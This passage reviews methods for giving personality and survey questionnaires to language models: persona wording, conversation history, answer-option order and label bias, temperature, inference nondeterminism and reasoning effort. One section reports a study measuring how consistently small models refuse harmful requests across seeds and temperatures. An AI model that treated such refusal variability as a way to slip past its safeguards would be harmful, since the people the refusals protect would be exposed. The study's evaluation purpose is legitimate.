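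The persona descriptions also have to include enough information about the traits being tested. The description of Antonia Crockett, for example, gives little hint of whether she starts quarrels. If a description doesn't indicate how the persona would answer an item, the persona cannot explain much of the variation, and the artifact share rises even if the model is no more sensitive to wording. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results look worse, especially on the Short Dark Triad. Five personas chosen to differ sharply in extraversion would probably have produced a lower artifact share on the extraversion items.

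There is evidence that a persona can change answers considerably. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models on workplace questionnaires. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager, and changing nothing else, moved scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, while switching the person's gender moved them by 0.06. The real survey respondents showed a similar difference between managers and non-managers, and no significant difference between men and women.

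Another assumption is that the probabilities at the first answer position represent what the model would answer. In most of the models, 10 to 15 percent of the probability fell on tokens that were not answer options, and in the two larger Ministral models more than 30 percent did. This leakage cannot explain the whole effect, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had almost none and their average distances were still 0.63 and 0.58. But this comparison does not show that the first-token probabilities match the answers these models would write out, and some scoring rules exaggerate sensitivity to prompts.

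Models of up to 14 billion parameters may not represent much larger ones, and Schwager and colleagues draw no conclusion about models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

### Larger and newer models

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested open models of up to 405 billion parameters with 100 paraphrases of each item. Larger models generally varied less in their answers to the same item, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Paraphrasing the items increased the variation beyond what reordering them caused in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but had no significant effect in the 19 smaller models. That fits the explanation for the small Llama model, since a model has to process an item's wording before a paraphrase can affect it. Larger models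 may therefore be less prone to some prompt artifacts while revealing others that smaller models don't show.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared two instructions on nine commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The English versions differ only in their openings, "You are now completing the" questionnaire and "Please complete the following" questionnaire, and in a few other small changes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini shifted relatively little between the two instructions. Other models shifted more, sometimes mainly in one language. The change in wording affected the questionnaire on moral values most.

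Two features of the comparison make the shifts hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues ran one instruction in April 2026 and the other in late June, so a change to a model in between could also have produced the shifts, as they acknowledge. Alternating the two instructions on the same days would have avoided this. They also average the absolute differences between runs, so ordinary variation between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt. The GPT-5.4 models were among the most repeatable, which may partly explain why they look insensitive to wording.

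Translation changes the wording more drastically. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave the same 30 profiles to models in Lithuanian and in English, and the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between two runs in the same language. The shift ranged from 0.13 points in GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 in a version of Grok 4.1. The study included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, so the effect is not limited to small models. But translation may also change what an item means to people, and the study had no human respondents in English.

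None of these studies tests every persona with several equivalent wordings, so none of them shows what share of a frontier model's result is an artifact of the wording. Many researchers still use a single wording. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, tried several prompts, kept the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers, and gave it to 22 models in Russian. They chose it without looking at the scores, which guards against picking a prompt for its results. They found high neuroticism in almost all the models. Shao and colleagues told their models to answer as AI systems, in Chinese and English, and found high emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, in most of them. The two studies also used different models, questionnaires and languages, so comparing them cannot show whether the prompts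 explain the opposite results.

Researchers can use several wordings so that no single one determines the average. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) randomly assigns each simulated respondent one of three instructions and one of three persona wordings, and keeps them for all 100 questions. But if one instruction leads respondents to describe themselves more favorably, all their conscientiousness answers shift together, and Cronbach's alpha rises even if the personas are equally conscientious. The same problem arises with the 1,250 simulated test takers of Serapio-García and colleagues, who differed partly in their instructions. A researcher can check for it by calculating alpha separately for each wording.

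### Earlier answers in the conversation

A model that receives each questionnaire item in a new conversation has no access to the earlier items, whereas a person filling in the questionnaire can remember them. In *CAPE* (Context-Aware Personality Evaluation), Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 120 personality items, both separately and in one conversation that included the earlier answers. For each test they ran the questionnaire three times, changing one thing between runs, such as the wording of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of items that received the same score in all three runs.

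| Model | New instruction: alone | New instruction: with history | Paraphrased items: alone | Paraphrased items: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26 | 21 | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53 | 33 | 54 | 85 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 46 | 66 | 58 | 65 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 26 | 33 | 28 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 17 | 55 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 77 | 47 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 43 | 54 | 63 |

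Keeping the history made answers more consistent across paraphrased items in five of the seven models, but across instructions in only three. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gains to in-context learning, in which the earlier answers act as examples of how to answer. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did not benefit in either test. Tosato and colleagues found a similar split by size: history made their four largest models more consistent and the smaller ones much less so.

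Including the conversation history made answers more consistent, but it also markedly shifted the personality profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo from those they produced when they answered each item separately. A researcher who compares a single-item study with a whole-questionnaire study may therefore find a difference in "personality" that comes from the format.

Sandhan and colleagues also tested how much the models rely on the conversation history by changing every earlier answer in it to option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate". The models had originally chosen (c) for only two or three of the 120 items. After the change, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. Sandhan and colleagues take the GPT models' smaller shift as a sign of intrinsic personality, but it shows only that something besides the history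 affects the answers. A general habit of avoiding the middle option would have the same effect.

When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one context, agreement between the items is hard to interpret. Lin argues that if a superficial feature of the prompt determined the first answer, later answers may agree with it only because the model continues text coherently. High internal consistency would then be weak evidence of a trait. Asking each item separately removes this influence but can also remove useful information. *Plausible but Not Valid* divided a questionnaire among 12 separate calls, repeating the persona in each, and some models' scores differed greatly from those of a single call. This difference alone does not show which format represented the persona better.

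Unrelated conversation can also affect test results. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores on an eating-disorder questionnaire rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models, even though scores were very similar across separate conversations. *Stable Personas* (2026) found almost no change in personas' self-reports between the 6th and 18th turn, but observers' ratings of the high-intensity personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt presented the persona. So questionnaire scores can stay steady while the behavior they are meant to reflect changes.

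Sandhan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-Turbo take the Big Five Inventory while playing 32 fictional characters from works such as *Harry Potter*, and compared its scores with human ratings of the characters. Keeping the history raised the share of items with identical scores across three runs from 35 to 51 percent. The average error against the human ratings fell only from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers. With GPT-4-Turbo, the characters also became much more consistent but only slightly closer to the human ratings.

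## The order and labels of the answer options

Anyone who gives a model a questionnaire item with a list of permitted answers has to choose the order of the answers and the symbol that labels each one. Researchers usually assume that neither choice affects the result. On this assumption, the model should give "agree strongly" the same probability if it moves from the bottom of the list to the top, or if its label changes from "5" to "A". The Llama models that reacted more to new option symbols than to new instructions make this doubtful.

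The assumption can fail through position bias, a pull towards an option because of its place in the list, such as first or last, or through label bias, a pull towards an option because of its symbol, such as the letter A. Both affect the response distribution because the probability of "A" depends on how often "A" follows prompts of this kind as well as on how well the first answer fits the question. Normalizing the probabilities doesn't separate these influences. Because A always comes first in an ordinary list, a researcher can't tell the two biases apart without varying the letters and positions independently.

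### One model, two scores

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to whichever option comes first and 0.10 to each of the other four, whatever the item.

| Order of the options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending (1 comes first) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Descending (5 comes first) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Average of these two | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
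| Average of all five rotations | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.0 |

The model disagrees with "Is talkative" in one order and agrees with it in the other. Averaging the two orders puts the mean at the midpoint, but the distribution is still concentrated at both ends, which looks like a population split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Full rotation starts the list from each answer in turn (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and so on), so each answer appears once in each position. If the model gives one position a probability of 0.60 and the other four 0.10 each, every answer then averages (0.60 + 4 × 0.10)/5 = 0.20.

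Reverse-keyed items hide part of the problem. On the eight extraversion items, five of which are forward-keyed, this model scores (5 × 2 + 3 × 4)/8 = 2.75 in ascending order and 3.25 in descending order. The gap between the two orders shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.5, and both scores look like an ordinary person's.

### Separating position from label

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied the order and the labels of the answer options independently. They gave GPT-4 three sets of items, for example three sets of five countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first, or farther from it. They filled the sets at random, so an unbiased model would pick the earlier option, and each label, half the time. GPT-4 picked the earlier option in 63 percent of cases, and it picked B over C in 74 percent.

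Replacing the letters with symbols such as % and * weakened the label bias but strengthened the position bias. GPT-4 picked the earlier option 73 percent of the time with symbols and 54 percent with letters. The most natural version of the prompt lists the sets in the order A, B, C and asks which is closer. In that version both biases favoured B, and GPT-4 chose it 92 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random changed almost nothing. A similar sentence made Llama 3.1 switch from favouring the earlier option to favouring the later one.

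Brucks and Toubia then took the majority answer over all 32 versions of each prompt, and the preference for either set disappeared. Since a coin flip would also be unbiased, they tested accuracy separately with single words, comparing the majority answers with a rough independent measure of similarity. Combining the versions also made GPT-4 more accurate by this measure.

### Census questions in random order

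Combining orders does not always produce a better answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results describe earlier generations. Each prompt listed the answers after the letters A, B and so on, and the researchers took the normalized probabilities of those letters as the model's response.

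With the answers in the survey's own order, how evenly a model spread its probability depended on the model and hardly on the question. Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, and most answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. The models spread their answers about equally on both. To measure label bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answers among the letters and calculated

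A-bias = P(the model chooses "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. If the options in the invented example had letters, that model's A-bias would be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in the small ones, and it persisted when "A" did not stand at the top of the list.

They then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a large sample when there were too many. The answers of the base models, which are trained only to continue text, became almost uniform regardless of model size or question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, whose answers came closest to the census, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

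This result also undermines claims about whom the models represent. Earlier work reported that base models best reflect the opinions of groups such as people with lower incomes and political moderates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers are the most evenly spread across the options. A model that answers at random will therefore resemble them more than it resembles groups with pronounced opinions.

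The order of the options could have caused the poor match with the census even if the answers did carry content. In that case, averaging over both orders should reveal the content. Suppose that half of a model's response comes from position and half from content, and that the content alone would give 90 percent "No" on the childbirth question. The position half averages out to an even split, so the model would answer "No" 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 percent of the time. The base models' averages were close to even, so position and label had not been hiding much content.

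The correction fixes only one auxiliary assumption. Base models may be unable to use lettered lists, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest as a reason for the small models' strong bias toward A. The prompts also did not describe a person, so an even split on the question about sex is reasonable. The result is evidence against reading these distributions as the answers of some population, but it does not show that models' answers never depend on the question.

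Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked eleven models to rate short descriptions of people, with the rating scale in both directions. Most of the models, like the human respondents, rated unemployed people and people who spoke no German as socially more distant. The descriptions therefore still affected the ratings when the scale was reversed, though the study did not rotate the options through every position.

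### The Beck Depression Inventory upside down

The Beck Depression Inventory consists of 21 groups of four statements, numbered from 0 for the mildest ("I do not feel sad") to 3 for the most severe. The total runs from 0 to 63, and clinicians divide that range into severity bands. In *R.U.Psycho?*, which introduces software for giving such questionnaires to models, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave three models the inventory twice, once with the statements in each group in the usual order and once in reverse order. The models answered as personas that consisted only of a title and a surname. For the reversed version, the scoring code replaced each answer x with 3 − x, so that a high total again meant more depression.

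With the options in their usual order, Qwen 2.5 72B scored as normal, GPT-4o mini as having a mild mood disturbance, and Llama 3.1 70B as moderately depressed. In the inverted version, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell enough to put them in a lower severity band, while Qwen's rose slightly. The personas were the same in both versions, so Llama's rating of moderately depressed depended partly on the order and numbering of the options.

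It is unclear which of the two was responsible, because the inversion also renumbered the statements. The worst statement moved to the top of the list and became number 0. A complete design would have four versions:

| Version | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0, mildest | 3, worst |
| Reversed, numbers stay in place | 0, worst | 3, mildest |
| Reversed, numbers move with the statements | 3, worst | 0, mildest |
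| Standard order, numbers reversed | 3, mildest | 0, worst |

Schelb and colleagues compared the first two versions. The lower scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama are equally consistent with a bias towards the end of the list and a bias towards the digit 3. Comparing the first version with the third would isolate the effect of position, and comparing it with the fourth would isolate the effect of the number.

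The renumbering also breaks the convention, followed in most text about the inventory, that 0 means the absence of a symptom. A model that relies on this convention would answer 0 in the inverted version, and the scoring code would record the most severe statement, raising the score. Qwen's score did rise slightly, but a bias towards the top of the list could also explain that.

### Order effects in people

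People tend to favor early options in surveys they read and late options in surveys they hear. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, looked for the same effects in nine models. They used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and asked each version of a question 25 times.

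The researchers expected the models to favour the first option, since they receive written text, but all nine favoured the last one. When the option that normally came first moved to the end, every model chose it more often, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often. Larger models changed their answers less when the order changed. Llama-3.3-70B gave exactly the same distribution of answers in both orders on half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on none.

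The size of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B may have a second cause. In the example that Rupprecht and colleagues print, "Don't know" comes last in the normal order and first in the reversed one. A model that favors the last option would often answer "Don't know" in the normal order, and Llama-3.1-8B did have a high rate of non-response. Reversing the list moves "Don't know" out of last place, so it would take fewer answers from the other options. The paper also describes the reversal inconsistently. In the printed example each number moves with its answer, but according to the text the numbers stay in place. The study therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of position from that of label.

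The resemblance to people who hear a survey read aloud is probably superficial. GPT-4 tended to choose the earlier option in the comparison of sets, and the models in the census study tended to choose the option labelled A wherever it appeared. *GYROval*, a 2026 benchmark of cultural values, reviews this literature and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is disputed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues judged their results consistent with those of Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that models' biases on survey questions are generally not human-like.

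People and models also differ on yes-or-no questions. People tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study by Braun in which models leaned towards "No" in English, and reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme biases towards one answer. Shuffling the options does not remove this bias, because the label is itself the answer. The researcher has to reword the question so that the same opinion requires the opposite word.

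### What averaging over orders leaves behind

Order can change many individual answers but have little effect on overall results. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare pairs of items in both orders. The order changed the winner in almost 9 percent of pairs, but the item scores from the two orders correlated at 0.98. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the position of the options determined whether the model abstained for 7.8 percent of the items in a test of social bias, but a single fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points.

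Errors cancel in this way only if they point in different directions, but a questionnaire with a single rating scale pushes every raw answer the same way. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of its samples from a small model, Phi-3-mini. The mean answers in the two directions differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The study kept both halves and converted the reversed answers back, which largely cancelled the pull towards one end in the mean.

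Cancelling the pull toward the first option does not recover the part of the answer that the pull replaced. Suppose that 40 percent of a model's answer to "Is talkative" comes from the first-option habit in the earlier example and 60 percent comes from the persona. If only the persona mattered, the outgoing person would average 4.5 and the shy one 2.5.

| Order | Outgoing persona | Shy persona | Gap |
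|---|---|---|---|
| Persona alone | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Ascending | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Descending | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Average of both orders | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

A predicted gap of 2.0 to 2.5 holds only in the first row, which no experiment can observe directly. Averaging across orders corrects the level but leaves the gap too small. Careless randomization can shrink the gap further. If the outgoing persona happens to receive the ascending order and the shy one the descending order, the gap is only 0.4. Each persona therefore needs the same set of orders.

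A researcher who blames position bias for the failed prediction can test that explanation. In this example, if position bias is the cause, each persona's score will rise by 0.8 points when the order changes from ascending to descending. If the scores don't change, a pull towards the first option did not shrink the gap. Something else in the harness might still have shrunk it, such as a pull towards the middle option, which stays in the middle when the scale is reversed. Rupprecht and colleagues found that most of their models chose the middle option more often as the scale grew longer.

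Reverse-keyed items give a researcher another way to detect a directional bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, took each respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items of a scale, F, and to the reverse-keyed items, R, before any flipping. With m as the midpoint of the scale,

trait = m + (F − R)/2

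bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A person who answers 4.5 on average to forward-keyed items and 1.5 to reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 4.5 and a bias of 0. The model that ignores the items has F = R = 2.0 in ascending order, which gives a trait score of 3.0 and a bias of −1.0. In descending order the trait score is still 3.0 and the bias is +1.0. The usual average of the eight extraversion items gave 2.75 in ascending order and 3.25 in descending order because more of them are forward-keyed than reverse-keyed.

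Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.4, on a 300-item Big Five inventory. They attributed 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models to response bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Larger models were only slightly less biased, and the commercial models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than people. Reversing the scale for the whole questionnaire did not solve the problem, because the bias still shifts all the items together, only in the other direction. They suggest reversing it for half of the items but have not tested this. They gave the models no personas, so their percentages describe differences between models, not between an outgoing and a shy persona.

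### When the order belongs to the test

Researchers can shuffle the answers to a question about someone's occupation because they have no natural order, but the answers on a rating scale do. A full rotation includes lists such as "neither agree nor disagree, agree a little, agree strongly, disagree strongly, disagree a little", which people would find odd and which no validation study of the Big Five Inventory used. Getting the uniform distribution in the first example therefore requires changing the instrument. Reversal keeps the steps in sequence, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents its answer options in both directions without shuffling them. The average of the two directions can then be used as a mean, but a cluster of answers at both ends is not evidence of polarized opinions.

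The standard order also matters for comparisons with people. The Beck inventory's severity bands apply to scores from people who read the mildest statement first, so a total from the inverted version, or an average of the two versions, has no established band. A researcher who wants to place a model in a band has to use the standard order, and can also report the inverted version to check whether the result depends on the order.

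*Stance Drift* (2026) goes further and treats the effect of the conventional order, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", as part of how surveys work in the real world. Reversing the order barely changed its main result, from 0.570 to 0.584. The general argument for leaving order effects in holds only if the model's order effect resembles the human one. If a model tends towards the last option and human readers towards the first, keeping the conventional order leaves the test unchanged but does not reproduce the human error in its norms.

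## Decoding settings and repeated runs

The response distribution exists before the model writes its answer. The decoding settings, mainly temperature, determine how much of it the researcher sees. Many recent models also have a setting that controls how long they reason before they answer.

### Temperature and the tied personas

For each token v in its vocabulary, a model computes a score z(v), the logit. The program divides the logits by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

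P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / [the sum of exp(z(w)/T) over all tokens w]

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the program samples from the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and a higher one evens out the differences. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so programs treat that setting as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

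Suppose the two personas give these probabilities to the answers to "Is talkative":

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing persona | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Shy persona | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The average answer then depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Outgoing persona | Shy persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
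| 0.5 | 3.77 | 2.86 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.85 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.88 | 0.43 |

Under greedy decoding, both personas score 4, so the prediction that the outgoing one will score higher fails. At T = 1, the prediction holds, with expected scores of 3.45 for the outgoing persona and 2.85 for the other. The gap is largest at an intermediate temperature in the table, so a researcher who follows Meehl's advice to predict its size also has to specify the temperature.

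Greedy decoding assumes that the most probable answer represents the model. Here that answer has a probability of only 30 percent under either persona. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small change in probability or hide a large one. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model choosing between two brands of diapers after one cuts its price. If the probability of choosing the discounted brand rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the greedy answer switches, and the model looks very sensitive to price. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the greedy answer stays the same.

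A researcher who blames greedy decoding for the tie can test this by running both personas many times at T = 1. Sun and Zhang prove that the share of runs giving each answer approaches the model's probability for that answer, as long as the program samples at T = 1 from the whole vocabulary. If the averages still match after many runs, greedy decoding did not hide a difference.

The number of runs matters. With one sampled answer per persona, the outgoing persona scores higher only 52.5 percent of the time, the two tie 20 percent of the time, and the shy persona scores higher 27 percent of the time. With 30 runs each, the outgoing persona has the higher average about 96 percent of the time.

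### Runs as retests and as people

One way researchers interpret repeated runs is to assume that a second run is like testing the same person again. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave 31 models the same 30 employee profiles 20 times each and calculated an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between profiles rather than between runs. The correlation ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. For 23 of the models, it matched or exceeded 0.78, the average in published retests of people.

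Comparing agreement between runs with human test-retest reliability favors the models, because a person who retakes a test after some weeks may have changed, whereas each new run draws from the same distribution. High agreement between runs therefore shows mainly that the distribution is concentrated on a few answers. Lowering the temperature raises the agreement without changing anything else about the model, and perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would give a correlation of 1.

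Close agreement between repeated runs can mean little. On the item "I don't like changes", the 20 answers for each profile had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points. GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of its 560 runs. Its average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07, but its answers showed almost none of the differences between the people.

The other interpretation treats each run as a different person. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums of up to £12, and simulated 30 "LLM-participants" per model and condition. Each participant had a number that fixed which gambles it saw and in what order, but no persona. When every sum had its own prompt, all 30 rated the same 40 outcomes, so their ratings could differ only because of randomness in sampling and on the servers.

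For Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted scale of feeling was 24.3 points larger for gains than for losses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 23.6 to 24.9. This narrow interval shows that 30 runs were enough to estimate the model's behavior under that prompt precisely. It does not describe a population, and more runs can narrow it further. In the persona example, 1,000 runs would give the outgoing persona's average to within about 0.04 points (one standard error), but a new template could still change that average by much more.

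The runs did diverge when Marks and Vollberg left each participant's earlier ratings in the prompt. Some participants then rated in proportion to the money, while others gave nearly the same strong rating to every gain. A chance difference in an early answer can affect later answers in this way. The participants are still one model with different histories rather than different people.

Researchers can raise the temperature to make a simulated sample look more varied. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, warn that the extra spread may come from bias or model noise as well as from real differences between respondents. In the example, a temperature of 1.5 spreads each persona's answers more widely and brings the two averages closer together.

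### How much temperature matters

*Plausible but Not Valid* tested temperature directly. Its outcome was the Psychometric Similarity Score (PSS), which measures how closely a simulated sample resembles the human one on a scale from 0 to 1:

PSS = 0.25 D + 0.25 C + 0.20 R + 0.20 M + 0.10 G

D compares the distributions of answers, C compares the correlations between items, and R compares the internal consistency of one scale. M compares the indirect effect of attitudes toward change on work performance through engagement. G compares differences between groups, such as managers and other employees.

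The sweep covered six temperatures from 0 to 1.5, with five models and 30 respondents per setting. Two of the models ran at a fixed temperature regardless of the value requested, so each model's six results were repeats of one condition. The variation among those repeats gave a measure of the study's noise.

| Model | Did the temperature change? | Highest minus lowest PSS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 0.12 |
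| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Yes | 0.15 |

Only Qwen's scores varied by more than the noise, and they showed no trend with temperature. The highest was at T = 0 and the lowest at 0.7. By comparison, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 across the 37 models in the main experiment, and adding a full profile to the prompt raised the score by 0.18 on average. The study concludes that temperature has a negligible effect compared with the choice of model and the persona.

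For the PSS this is a fair conclusion, but a noise floor of about 0.1 would hide any smaller effect. The score also combines 68 items and measures distance from the human data, so two temperatures could produce different answers that are equally far from it. And temperature can't change much when a model gives the same answer in 552 of 560 runs. It can affect the personas in the example far more because their distributions are flat.

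Single decisions are more sensitive. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the verdict from one run with the majority verdict from all five:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
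|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run agrees with the five-run verdict | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |

These figures somewhat overstate agreement, since the single run is one of the five. They also measure only repeatability. In the persona example, one greedy run would always agree with five greedy runs, and all of them would produce a tie.

The two studies are compatible because random variation in individual answers partly cancels out in a total score. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 79 percent of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 50 percent at 1.0. Its accuracy over the whole test fell only from 64.5 to 61.6 percent. Llama 3.3 70B was much more consistent, giving the same answer at least nine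 times on 98 percent of the questions at 0.3 and 94 percent at 1.0.

An extraversion score averages only eight items, so it is closer to one of Larsen's single verdicts than to a score on a long test. If all eight items behaved like "Is talkative" in the example, one run per persona at T = 1 would put the averages in the predicted order only about 80 percent of the time.

### Different outputs at temperature 0

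Greedy decoding often returns different text on repeated runs, though it should return the same text every time. Larsen compared the five runs at temperature 0 character by character. All five were identical for 73.4 percent of the prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6 percent with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the rounding errors change with the size of the batch, which depends on traffic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Simon Willison, argues that this is the main reason repeated runs give different outputs. People often attribute the variation instead to graphics processors finishing parallel additions in an unpredictable order. When two tokens are almost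 equally probable, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

Rounding would not affect the tied personas, because 0.30 and 0.25 are too far apart. Rounding matters more when a model writes several sentences before its answer, since each word is another chance for a near-tie.

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can remove this source of noise, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a deterministic version of SGLang, a program for serving models, runs about 34 percent slower on average. This version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above 0.

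Scoring can also add noise. In 154 cases, Qwen's five greedy responses to a prompt were identical, but Larsen's judge model gave them mixed labels in 9 of those cases. A researcher who saw only the labels would have attributed the variation to Qwen.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Developers let researchers switch this on or off, or choose an effort level such as "low" or "high". The probability of an answer k then depends on the reasoning text s that comes before it:

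P(k) = the sum of P(s) × P(k | s) over all possible reasoning texts s

Suppose 60 percent of the outgoing persona's reasoning texts lead to a near-certain 5, and the other 40 percent lead to a near-certain 2 because of some other detail. Each run looks confident, but the average over many runs is 3.8. Greedy decoding produces only one of these texts. A researcher who compares two reasoning-effort levels also assumes that more reasoning helps the model express the same respondent rather than creating a different one.

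The evidence from 2026 suggests modest effects that vary by model. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared minimal and high effort in six models and measured the shift in scores as a paired effect size (the average shift divided by its spread across respondents). Repeating the test without changing the effort gives a shift of about 0.09. GPT-5.4 shifted by 0.37 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.31, while three other models shifted by 0.16 or 0.17. GPT-5.4's scores did not move in the same direction on every scale. High effort raised PSS scores in three models and lowered them in the other three.

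*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) simulated individual survey respondents and found that reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. However, it raised the spread of Gemma 4's answers from 83 to 93 percent of the human level. So reasoning can make the spread of a sample's answers more human without predicting individuals much better.

These comparisons assume that the setting does what its name suggests. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied the effort level on forced-choice questions. Claude Opus 5 reasoned before only 21.8 percent of its answers at maximum effort, because the level does not force the model to reason. The paper found no effect of effort level on the choices, but this is weak evidence about whether reasoning every time would change them.

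Switching reasoning off also doesn't reliably make a model answer directly. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with reasoning off. On multiple-choice questions, the share of responses with nothing before the answer ranged from almost none to 95 percent across models.

Reasoning effort can also change together with temperature. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether models comply with US employment law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature 0 without reasoning and at temperature 1 with it, so the study does not attribute the difference in results to reasoning alone. If a persona test switched reasoning on in the same way, a tie between personas could disappear merely because the test no longer used greedy decoding.

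### Settings that the provider fixes or hides

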